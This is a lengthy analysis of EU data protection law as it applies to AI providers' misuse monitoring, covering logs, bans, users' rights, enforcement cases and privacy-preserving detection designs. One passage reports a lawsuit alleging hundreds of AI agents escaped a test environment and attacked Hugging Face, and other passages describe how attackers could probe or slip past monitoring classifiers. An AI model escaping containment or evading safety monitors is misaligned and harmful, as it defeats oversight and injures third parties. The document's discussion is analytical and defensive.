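
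A provider could combine these options. It could block the conversation temporarily, have a generalist on duty in Dublin check the excerpts, and then send them to the expert. If the check took half an hour, the expert would have them by 2:40 Lyon time. The provider would need about five generalists and no second expert on water pumps. For most flags, this would reduce speed and accuracy only slightly, although someone would have to build the redaction software before the Court ruled.

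Occasionally the excerpts wouldn't be enough. If the Dublin reviewer believed that someone was about to tamper with a city's drinking water, and the expert needed the full text to judge the threat, the provider could try to justify a single transfer under the "compelling legitimate interests" exception. It would then have to inform the DPC and the user.

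## What can users and campaign groups do about monitoring?

People in Europe can ask an AI company what it has recorded about them, object to its monitoring and challenge a ban. If the company refuses, they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, alone or through a campaign group such as noyb. Nobody in Europe seems to have used these powers against misuse monitoring yet.

### Finding out about a flag

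Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company to tell users, when it collects their data, why it wants the data, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. Companies usually do this in a privacy policy. A user won't learn from the policy that a classifier has just scored her prompt as possible fraud, and the GDPR doesn't require the company to alert her.

Article 14 gives a similar right to people whose data came from someone else, such as the clerk whose emails the woman pasted. But a company doesn't have to contact them individually if that would take disproportionate effort, and contacting everyone a chatbot's users mention would. It must publish the information instead, which won't help a clerk who has no reason to look for it.

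The right of access in Article 15 is much more useful. Anyone can ask for a copy of their data, normally free and without giving a reason, and the company usually has a month to answer. Classifier scores and reviewers' notes are personal data, so the woman could ask for those as well as her chats. In December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ruled that Meta must disclose all the personal data it has on its users, along with the source, recipients and purpose. Max Schrems had brought that case in 2014, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*

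Users may also be able to find out when someone read their chats. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S could learn on what dates and for what purposes its staff had looked up his records, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights. Under its 30-day rule, Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, so it should be able to answer a similar request.

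Users can ask the company to correct a wrong flag. They can also object to the monitoring itself under Article 21, giving reasons specific to their situation. For example, a journalist might explain that her chats contain a source's documents. The company must then stop monitoring her chats unless it has compelling reasons that override hers.

The company would nearly always have such reasons for a live scan, but it would find it harder to justify keeping a copy of a journalist's documents for 30 days when no classifier had flagged them. But as with erasure requests, the copy may be gone before the company has to answer, so the objection would mainly protect her future chats.

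### When software closes the account

Article 22 generally bars a company from letting software alone make a decision that has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing to answer one prompt is unlikely to be serious enough, but closing a freelance programmer's paid account probably is, because it ends a contract and could lose her work.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a ban could count as automated if reviewers nearly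 always follow the classifier.

A Dutch case about Uber is even closer to an AI company's situation. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said that staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A genuine review of every ban, at five minutes each, would have taken about 120,000 hours, or roughly 130 people working full time for six months. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers who would never complain, but with so many bans, software probably decided a large share of them.

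Instant automated bans can be lawful under Article 22, which allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An AI company could argue that it can't safely offer its service under a contract without instant bans. It would then have to let users put their case to a person who can reverse the decision. For most bans, Article 22 therefore requires a working appeals process more than human approval in advance.

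The rule is stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as a flag for extremism that reveals someone's political opinions. The company then needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, so an automatic ban for extremism is harder to justify than one for writing ransomware.

### How much must the company explain?

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her too risky. The Court held that she could demand an understandable explanation of how the software had used her data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

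That kind of explanation helps a borrower, who can pay off a debt and apply again, but it would also help an attacker. If a company revealed that it reviews accounts after three malware flags, a criminal could stop at two and open another account. An attacker could also use the right of access to test the classifier, by sending 200 versions of a forbidden prompt and then asking for the score of each. The month's wait for an answer would slow this down. The company can also refuse excessive requests, but it could be hard to argue that a first request is excessive.

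The GDPR allows a company to withhold some of this. Under Article 15(4), a person's right to a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others. Recital 63 includes trade secrets among those rights, but adds that a company shouldn't use them to refuse all information. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A safety team can accept this, because a regulator can inspect the detection rules without publishing them.

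Section 60 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 gives a safety team a more suitable argument than trade secrecy, since the team's main worry is attackers, not competitors. The section restricts people's rights where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime. A company would still have to explain why a particular detail would help criminals.

No court seems to have applied these rules to an AI company's flags. A banned user could probably expect the following:

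| What the user asks for | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Their own flagged prompts | The company must provide them if it still has them |
| The main reason for the ban | The company must explain it |
| Whether software alone made the decision | The company must answer |
| The classifier's scores | The company must usually provide them, unless they would help someone evade detection |
| Thresholds and the signals the classifier uses | The company can probably withhold them, but must show them to a regulator or court on request |
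| The name of another person who reported the user | The company can probably withhold it |

For example, the company could tell a user that it banned her because she asked for working ransomware on 3 June and kept rewording the request after the model refused. She could then show that a client had hired her to test its defences. An attacker would learn little from the same explanation, because he already knows what he typed.

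### Must users know that people read their chats?

A company must tell users who the recipients of their chats will be, even if it removes the users' names before sharing them. This matters to OpenAI. The news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that the company pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors rate the chatbot's replies and aren't looking for misuse, but OpenAI would have the same duty to inform users if they were.

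*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI first runs the chats through a program that strips out personal information, but says the program can make mistakes and miss uncommon identifiers. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from its users who have switched on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first.

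The Court of Justice had considered a similar arrangement a year earlier in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. People complained that the agency's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte.

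The Court accepted that coded comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way of finding out who wrote them. But they were personal data for the agency, which could identify the writers. The agency's duty to tell people about recipients arose when it collected the comments, so it didn't depend on whether Deloitte could later identify the writers. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which closely follows the GDPR.

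OpenAI therefore can't defend a missing notice by arguing that its contractors don't know whose chats they are reading. Constantin thinks the ruling settles the important part of the dispute. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer. It pointed to a help page after the article came out.

It is unclear how specific the notice must be. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of the recipients themselves, so OpenAI could argue that "service providers" is enough. A regulator could reply that this is hardly transparent, because many people would write differently if they expected a stranger to read their messages.

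In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people exercising their right of access can generally learn the names of those who received their data. A ChatGPT user could therefore ask which contracting firms received her chats.

### How noyb brings a case

Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a nonprofit can complain or sue on behalf of someone who has authorised it. Some countries also let groups act without naming an affected person. Germany's consumer federation brought its case against Snap's chatbot in its own name.

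A complaint costs nothing to file and usually goes to the authority in the user's own country. If it concerns OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that authority would normally involve Ireland's Data Protection Commission. If the authority rejects the complaint or does nothing, the campaign group noyb can take the authority to court. Noyb can also help the user sue the company directly.

As of late 2026, noyb counted 890 cases, 408 of them pending, and €2 billion in fines resulting from its work. It filed only 21 new complaints in 2025, so it has to choose its targets. It is also campaigning against the proposed Article 88bis, and *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reported in July that noyb is planning a lawsuit over data transfers to the United States.

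Complaints by noyb can take years to resolve. In October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined Microsoft's advertising company Xandr €8.5 million over a complaint noyb filed in 2020. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had to investigate part of a 2018 complaint against Meta.

The group's main cases against AI companies have concerned false answers, training data and workers:

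| Company | Year | Complaint | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | ChatGPT gave a public figure's wrong date of birth, and OpenAI wouldn't correct it | No published decision found |
| Meta | 2024–2025 | Meta planned to train AI on users' posts | Meta paused for about a year, then went ahead |
| X | 2024 | X trained its Grok chatbot on users' posts | X gave up some of the data in a separate case brought by the DPC |
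| OpenAI | 2025 | ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as a child murderer | No published decision found |
| Scale AI | 2026 | The company tracked people who train AI models and made them verify their identity with biometric data | Filed in October |

The Scale AI case concerns the surveillance of workers, not the monitoring of what chatbot users type. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* describes five complaints in four countries about Outlier, a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers.

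No European complaint or lawsuit by noyb or anyone else against misuse monitoring itself has come to light. One likely reason is that most people never learn that a classifier has flagged them. Those who find out because of a ban may have broken the rules, which would make them poor clients for a test case. A better client would be a security tester whose provider banned her by mistake and gave her no useful explanation.

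### What damages can users claim?

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a person must prove actual harm as well as a breach, although the harm doesn't have to be serious. In *Quirin Privatbank*, decided in September 2025, it accepted that fear or annoyance can count if the person proves it.

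In the best-known award for an unlawful transfer, the General Court ordered the European Commission in January 2025 to pay Thomas Bindl, a German citizen, €400 (Reuters, *In a first, EU Court fines EU*). He had registered for a conference on an EU website using its "Sign in with Facebook" option, which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. The award came under the law for EU institutions, not Article 82, but courts are likely to treat the two similarly.

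The €400 award may be overturned. The Commission has appealed, disputing both the transfer and the harm (Tar, *Misapplied GDPR rules are focus of EU Commission's appeal to top court*, 2025). Bindl had also claimed €800, saying the Commission hadn't properly answered his questions about his data. The General Court refused, and he appealed too (Court of Justice of the EU, *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl*, 2025). There doesn't seem to be a published judgment on either appeal.

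Other awards have been much larger or smaller. The General Court awarded €50,000 to a person whom the EU's anti-fraud office had identified in a press release that suggested guilt, according to JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that €100 might be reasonable for Facebook users who had lost control of their data in a leak.

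A user whose unflagged chat was kept unread in a log for 30 days might get no compensation, because she would struggle to prove any harm. The security tester could show lost income. If the company had also told other people that she was a criminal, her case would be more like the one against the anti-fraud office.

Few people would sue on their own for €100. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved groups sue on behalf of many consumers at once and ask for compensation, an order to stop the practice, or both. Each country decides whether its residents have to opt in to a claim or are included unless they opt out, but people living in other countries always have to opt in. The directive protects only consumers, so a company using Claude through the API couldn't benefit from it.

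Austria and Ireland approved noyb to bring collective claims in 2024. In 2025 it began preparing its first, against CRIF, an Austrian credit agency. noyb expects these claims to become its main new way of enforcing the law. Ireland would be the obvious place to sue most AI companies, but it largely bans outside investors from funding lawsuits, which makes a large claim hard to finance there.

### What happened to Italy's fine on OpenAI?

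Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT without first identifying a lawful basis, didn't inform people properly, didn't check users' ages, didn't report a data breach and didn't run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. None of these findings concerned misuse monitoring.

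The Tribunale di Roma (2026) never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that on 15 February 2024, when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its European establishment, the Garante lost the power to decide the case. The Garante issued its decision nine months after that date.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by February 2024, and it had sent the DPC only the ones that were continuing. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision.

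Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish DPC can take over the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the DPC will take over the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it can't, a company could escape a fine by opening a Dublin office shortly before a regulator decides its case. The EDPB opinion supports ADVANT Nctm's view, but it isn't legally binding.

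This gap would matter little for misuse monitoring, because OpenAI carries it out every day and the DPC can investigate it now. But the ruling does make it harder for the Italian or French authority to act before the DPC.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now contains only a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the decision from its website. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up Europe's enforcement record as "one fine, zero survivors". That count omits a €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika. Still, a company deciding how long to keep its logs has very few examples of enforcement to worry about.

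### How much could a company lose?

The maximum GDPR fine is 4% of annual revenue, or $2 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. If a million users each won €400 in damages, as Bindl did, the company would owe them €400 million. Both figures are ceilings for simple scenarios, not forecasts.

A $2 billion fine would be the largest ever under the GDPR. It would also exceed the €1.15 billion in fines that PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports for the EEA in 2025. An authority has to consider how serious the breach was, and can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB data cited by PPC Land.

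The €400 million figure assumes that all one million users join the claim, prove harm and receive as much as Bindl. If only 2% joined and each won €100, the company would owe €2 million. But a successful claim that automatically included every user could cost much more than €400 million, because a popular chatbot has far more than a million European users and the GDPR sets no limit on damages.

### What if a company monitors too little?

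Companies also face lawsuits for inadequate monitoring, some of which are already in court. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped their test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

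OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson replied that California's lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports.

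California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safety practices and counted each person as one violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

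This lawsuit concerns OpenAI's own test agents, so it doesn't put the company in conflict with the GDPR. OpenAI could record everything those agents do without keeping any customer's chats.

A lawsuit that Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026 bears more directly on misuse monitoring. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming it's downplaying safety issues* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites people who allegedly used ChatGPT while planning violent crimes. If such claims succeed, companies will have a strong financial reason to look harder for dangerous users, at least in the United States.

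European victims may soon have a similar argument. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. Someone injured in an attack planned with a chatbot could claim that the chatbot was defective because its misuse checks were too weak. The attacker's guilt wouldn't by itself reduce the company's liability, but the victim would have to show that better checks would probably have prevented the injury.

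## Can misuse be caught without the provider holding the logs?

For business customers, much misuse can probably be caught without the provider holding the logs. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account and let automated systems scan them. Anthropic and OpenAI both began offering this in autumn 2026, but neither offers it to consumers. There seem to be no public figures on how many attacks these systems miss.

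### Who is responsible for monitoring a business's traffic?

A hospital that buys access to a model is normally the controller for what its staff type, and the provider is its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the provider acts only on the hospital's documented instructions, lets the hospital audit it, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. Misuse monitoring is hard to fit into such a contract because the provider is partly checking on the customer whose instructions it must follow.

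A provider can try to remain a processor by writing the monitoring into the customer's instructions. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) included "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" in the processing that OpenAI does on the customer's behalf. But OpenAI decides which uses to look for, and customers need its approval to keep their prompts out of its abuse logs. Because customers can't freely withdraw the instruction, an authority might well treat OpenAI as a controller of those logs, even if the contract labels it a processor.

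Alternatively, the provider can accept that it is a separate controller. This is more accurate, but it makes more work for the hospital, which is then disclosing patients' data to another organisation for that organisation's own purposes. The hospital needs a lawful basis for the disclosure and an exception that allows it to share health data, and it has to tell patients who receives their data. The provider must also inform the patients, although it knows of them only through the hospital's prompts.

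Doctors and lawyers in Germany face a further problem, because section 203 of the criminal code punishes them for revealing their patients' or clients' secrets. They may share what a service provider needs to provide its service, but a log that an AI company keeps for its own safety purposes arguably goes beyond that.

Anthropic heard similar objections from the companies it consulted about its 30-day rule. A customer that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify every client and update contracts. Many customers also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already trained and cleared to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a US financial security group wanted to settle who would hold the data and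 the encryption keys, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

### How the EU institutions monitor their own staff

The European Commission runs an AI service called GPT@EC, which other EU institutions can also use. One of them is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), whose privacy notice for its own staff explains how the service works.

Staff log in with an official account and choose a model. Some models run on the Commission's servers and others in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. The AI Safety Scanner, a program that runs on the Commission's premises, checks all inputs and outputs of every model for suspicious activity, offensive language and harmful behaviour. The cloud provider's own abuse monitoring is switched off. The cloud models process each prompt in memory without storing it, and contracts restrict the cloud companies' access to prompts and answers.

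GPT@EC still has logs, though. The scanner works in real time and stores nothing for its own purposes, but a separate audit log keeps a record of every interaction for a year, compared with Anthropic's 30 days. It contains the user's ID, email address and IP address, the full prompt and answer, and the scanner's result. The service encrypts the chat details, and according to the notice nobody can read them, including system administrators. Presumably somebody can decrypt them, since the log would otherwise be little use in an audit, but the notice doesn't explain who.

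Responsibility depends on the purpose of the processing. The EDPS is the controller for what its staff do with the models. The Commission's IT department is the EDPS's processor when it provides the service, but a separate controller for security logging and safety monitoring. Microsoft and Amazon are only processors. A large company could divide responsibility in the same way, but it couldn't use the same lawful basis, because the institutions rely mainly on their public tasks.

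The arrangement suits an employer whose users are all identified officials, but it would be harder to run for a public chatbot, where anyone can open an account. The scanner has no published accuracy figures. Because it checks interactions as they happen, it may have the same trouble with slow attacks as other live classifiers. Microsoft also can't tell whether someone who has stolen an official's login is using the same technique on its other customers.

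### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described this step as a public beta and explained how the system works:

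1. An employee sends a prompt, and the live classifiers check it as usual.
2. The prompt and answer go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an account's credentials.
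4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and nobody may use them to train models or classifiers. One of Anthropic's original reasons for keeping logs was to study false alarms, but under EFS only the customer learns which alerts were wrong.

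Who runs the scanner depends on where the customer buys access. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. This arrangement is not yet available to customers of Microsoft's Foundry service.

The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers keep the data under their own retention policies. If a customer deleted everything after a day, the scanner would have little to compare. Anthropic presumably sets a minimum retention period, but its announcement doesn't give one.

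Companies have to apply for EFS and may not get access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage. The September announcement listed customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options. A regulator would therefore need to know which options a customer had switched on to tell who could read the logs.

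Nearly twelve weeks passed between the announcement and the beta. During that time, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR), and some products built on Claude could offer the same terms to their business customers. The live classifiers checked each of these customers' requests separately, an approach Anthropic had called insufficient in the September announcement. Anthropic has published nothing about attacks it missed among these customers, and without stored text it might never learn of any.

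### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The rollout to API customers began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective that summarises OpenAI's setup instructions.

EFS and OpenAI's system differ mainly in how much text they save. EFS stores the customer's traffic and scans it. OpenAI's system saves a prompt and answer only if a classifier refers them for further checks or a sampling rule selects them. It encrypts the pair and writes it to the customer's own storage, where it expires after 30 days. The customer isn't allowed to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of what is stored where. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI can't decrypt anything with its key alone.

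Saving less text is better for privacy, but it makes sampling important. Suppose the rule selects 1% of requests at random, an invented figure. If an attacker sends 400 requests and none triggers a classifier, there is about a 91% chance that at least two are stored, the minimum needed to link them. With 40 requests, the chance falls to 6%, so short, careful attacks would mostly escape detection.

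OpenAI also learns more than Anthropic appears to. When the system raises an alert, OpenAI receives its category and severity and can restrict the account on that basis. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI can also require a less private version, which it calls Private Retention, for particular models and customers. OpenAI then stores the encrypted logs on its own servers, but no person is allowed to review them unless the law requires it. For European customers, OpenAI's holding the data again raises questions about access from the United States.

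Neither company's system covers private individuals. Consumer ChatGPT plans are unchanged, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and EFS is for organisations. The woman in Lyon would benefit only if she were using her employer's account, and then her employer, rather than the provider, would be reading her prompts.

### Does moving the log solve the legal problem?

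If the provider doesn't hold the logs, a thief can't steal millions of conversations from it, a court can't order it to preserve them, and fewer strangers can read them. But the provider's software still processes personal data, so the provider still needs a defined role under the GDPR.

A company can be a controller even if it has no access to the text. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data because it had helped decide how and why Facebook processed the data, even though it received only anonymous statistics. An AI company that decides what counts as misuse, and scans for it, could be a joint controller for the same reason. It would then need an agreement with the customer under Article 26 of the GDPR that sets out who informs people and who answers their requests.

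The provider has a stronger argument that it is a processor if the customer can choose the storage period, switch off parts of the scan and receive every result. But the more control the customer has over the scan, the less it protects other people from the customer.

Moving a provider's safety log to the employer also gives the employer a way to monitor staff, because it can search what they asked an AI model, including questions about their health or their manager. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sided with an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the company had warned him in advance. German works councils have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour.

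The EDPS already tells its staff that it can ask the Commission for some GPT@EC information for disciplinary proceedings. An employer that wanted the archive only for safety could restrict it to conversations that triggered an alert and bar managers from searching it.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that the systems work as described. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), called OpenAI's design entirely feasible but hard to verify. He also argued that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating an incident to the customer.

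Confidential computing could help with verification. The scanner runs in a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The processor sends the customer's system a signed fingerprint of the software inside, and the system releases the key to decrypt the text only if the fingerprint matches a version the customer has approved. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every new classifier has a new fingerprint, so a provider responding to a new jailbreak would need thousands of customers to approve the change quickly, or to trust somebody else to approve it for them.

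### Simply switching abuse monitoring off

Before these systems existed, a business that didn't want its prompts in a safety log had to ask for an exemption. Google Cloud and OpenAI still grant exemptions, and Microsoft lets approved Azure OpenAI customers turn off the storage and human review of prompts.

OpenAI offers two versions of restricted logging. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but lets them use features that save conversations, while Zero Data Retention also disables saving in the main features of that kind. Under both, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules. API customers who want their content stored in any region outside the United States must first get approval for restricted logging. In Europe, the options include both of these versions, Private Retention, and a version that allows people to read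 flagged text. Even with regional storage, usage data and other metadata may leave the region.

An exemption leaves the live checks in place but normally rules out the scan across requests. EFS and Private Safety Processing are attempts to restore that scan without giving the provider the text. Where they work, a company will find it harder to argue that the only alternative to keeping its own log is having no log.

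### Designs that collect less from everyone

Consumers have no cloud account to hold logs and no security team to read alerts, so a provider can collect less data from them only by changing what it stores itself.

The simplest design scans each prompt in memory and keeps only its score, category and time. A later check of these records might show that an account triggered the "network intrusion" category six times in a week. But if the user disputed a ban, the only text of the chat the provider could review would be the user's own copy.

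Another design is to analyse conversations in groups, as in Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. The system then converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones, and writes a title and description for each group. It discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for private information. Analysts can then see, for example, that a group of users asked about debugging websites, without opening any conversations.

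In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test did not measure how many attackers Clio catches. Clio did help Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Such a network is easy to see in aggregate because many accounts do the same thing. A lone attacker with an unusual plan would fall below the minimum group size and not appear in the results.

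For safety work, Anthropic used a less private version of Clio, in which a small number of authorised staff could trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts. Clio also needs conversations to analyse, so it does more to limit how many people read the logs than to limit how much is logged.

Google researchers went further in 2025 with Urania, which analyses chatbot use under differential privacy. In its simplest form, this guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. For any set of results *S*, the probability of getting a result in *S* from *D* may be at most *e*^ε times the probability of getting one from *D*′. With ε at 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, so nobody can learn much about any single record from the published results. If a record covers everything one user typed, the output has to look almost the same whether or not an attacker is among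 the users, which protects each user's privacy but makes the output useless for catching the attacker. The method suits research into trends, such as whether requests for malware are rising.

A provider can also hide who sent each request without losing the ability to link them. A business customer would do this as follows:

1. It combines each user's ID with a secret key and computes a code, such as "7f3a".
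2. It sends the code with every request, so that the provider can link the user's requests without knowing who she is.
3. If the provider detects an attack, it tells the customer to block "7f3a", and the customer looks up the name.
4. The customer changes the key every month, so that nobody can link one month's requests to the next.

The key matters because without it, anyone with a list of email addresses could compute the codes and find the matches. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the codes might not be personal data for a provider with no realistic way of identifying the users. But the prompts often reveal who the user is, for example when she pastes in an email with her signature.

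Software can remove some of those details. OpenAI has released a privacy filter small enough to run on the user's device, where it can mask private information before the text is sent. Masking the clerk's name would do little harm to a fraud investigation, but masking the name of a water company could hide the most alarming part of a prompt.

Finally, a provider can keep different text for different periods. Suppose it keeps all text for three days, flagged text for 30 days, and text from confirmed attacks for two years. When a classifier flags a request, the system also saves that account's text from the previous three days. If the provider receives ten million prompts a day, 1% are flagged or saved with a flag, and 0.01% belong to confirmed attacks, it would hold about 34 million prompts, compared with 300 million in a full 30-day log. The system would delete an attacker's text after three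 days if no classifier had flagged the account by then, so the design relies on the classifiers noticing at least one step.

Article 35 requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Misuse monitoring almost certainly qualifies, because it scores people on a large scale, involves sensitive data and can lead to them losing their accounts. The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the company to consult its data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases.

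An assessment makes a company compare these designs before choosing one. For business traffic, the customer usually has to write the assessment, with the provider's help. A bank that adopts EFS would have to assess a scanner whose accuracy it probably can't test, so it should ask for the scanner's error rates before signing.

| Design | Text stored | Who can read it | Attacks that stay visible | Remaining legal problem |
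|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's 30-day log | Everything | Provider's approved reviewers, if flagged | Most attacks lasting up to a month, including across customers | Necessity |
| GPT@EC | Everything, encrypted, for a year | Officially nobody, though somebody presumably can decrypt it | Those visible in one interaction | Length of storage; monitoring of staff |
| EFS | The customer's traffic, in its own cloud | The customer | Attacks spread over many requests to one customer | Who is the controller; monitoring of staff |
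| Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Flagged and sampled text, in the customer's cloud | The customer | The same, if enough requests are flagged or sampled | The same |
| Exemption from abuse logs | None for safety purposes | Nobody at the provider | Those visible in one request | Few for the provider |
| Scores only | None | Nobody | Repeated flags on one account | Accuracy, because nobody can check a score |
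| Clio | Conversations, at least until analysis | Few or none, depending on the version | Many accounts doing the same thing | Still needs a lawful basis for the text |
| Pseudonymous codes | Depends on the log | Depends on the log | Repeated attempts by one user within a month | Text can reveal the user |
| Tiered retention | Everything for days, some for longer | Provider's reviewers, if flagged | Any attack with at least one flag | Whether each period is necessary |

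For a large business, EFS or Private Safety Processing looks like the best choice in the table. For consumers, tiered retention with pseudonymous codes seems the easiest to defend, because a reviewer can still check a flag and most text is deleted within days. Nobody has shown that this approach would catch as many attacks as keeping a full log.

### What if the customer is the attacker?

EFS sends its alerts to the customer. This works well if a thief has stolen the customer's API key, because the customer has every reason to act and its staff know whether the activity was theirs. But if the customer is a front for a criminal group, the alerts would show the group which activities the scanner had noticed, and the group could adjust its methods until the alerts stopped. A Russian espionage group has already used AI agents to rebuild its malware until security software no longer detected it.

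Anthropic's published descriptions don't make clear whether the company also learns of each alert. Anthropic's rules and live classifiers still apply, so an attacker who makes obviously dangerous requests could lose access anyway. Vetting applicants also helps, since a criminal group would struggle to pass as a systemically important bank. Posing as a software start-up would be easier, so EFS becomes riskier as Anthropic admits smaller companies.

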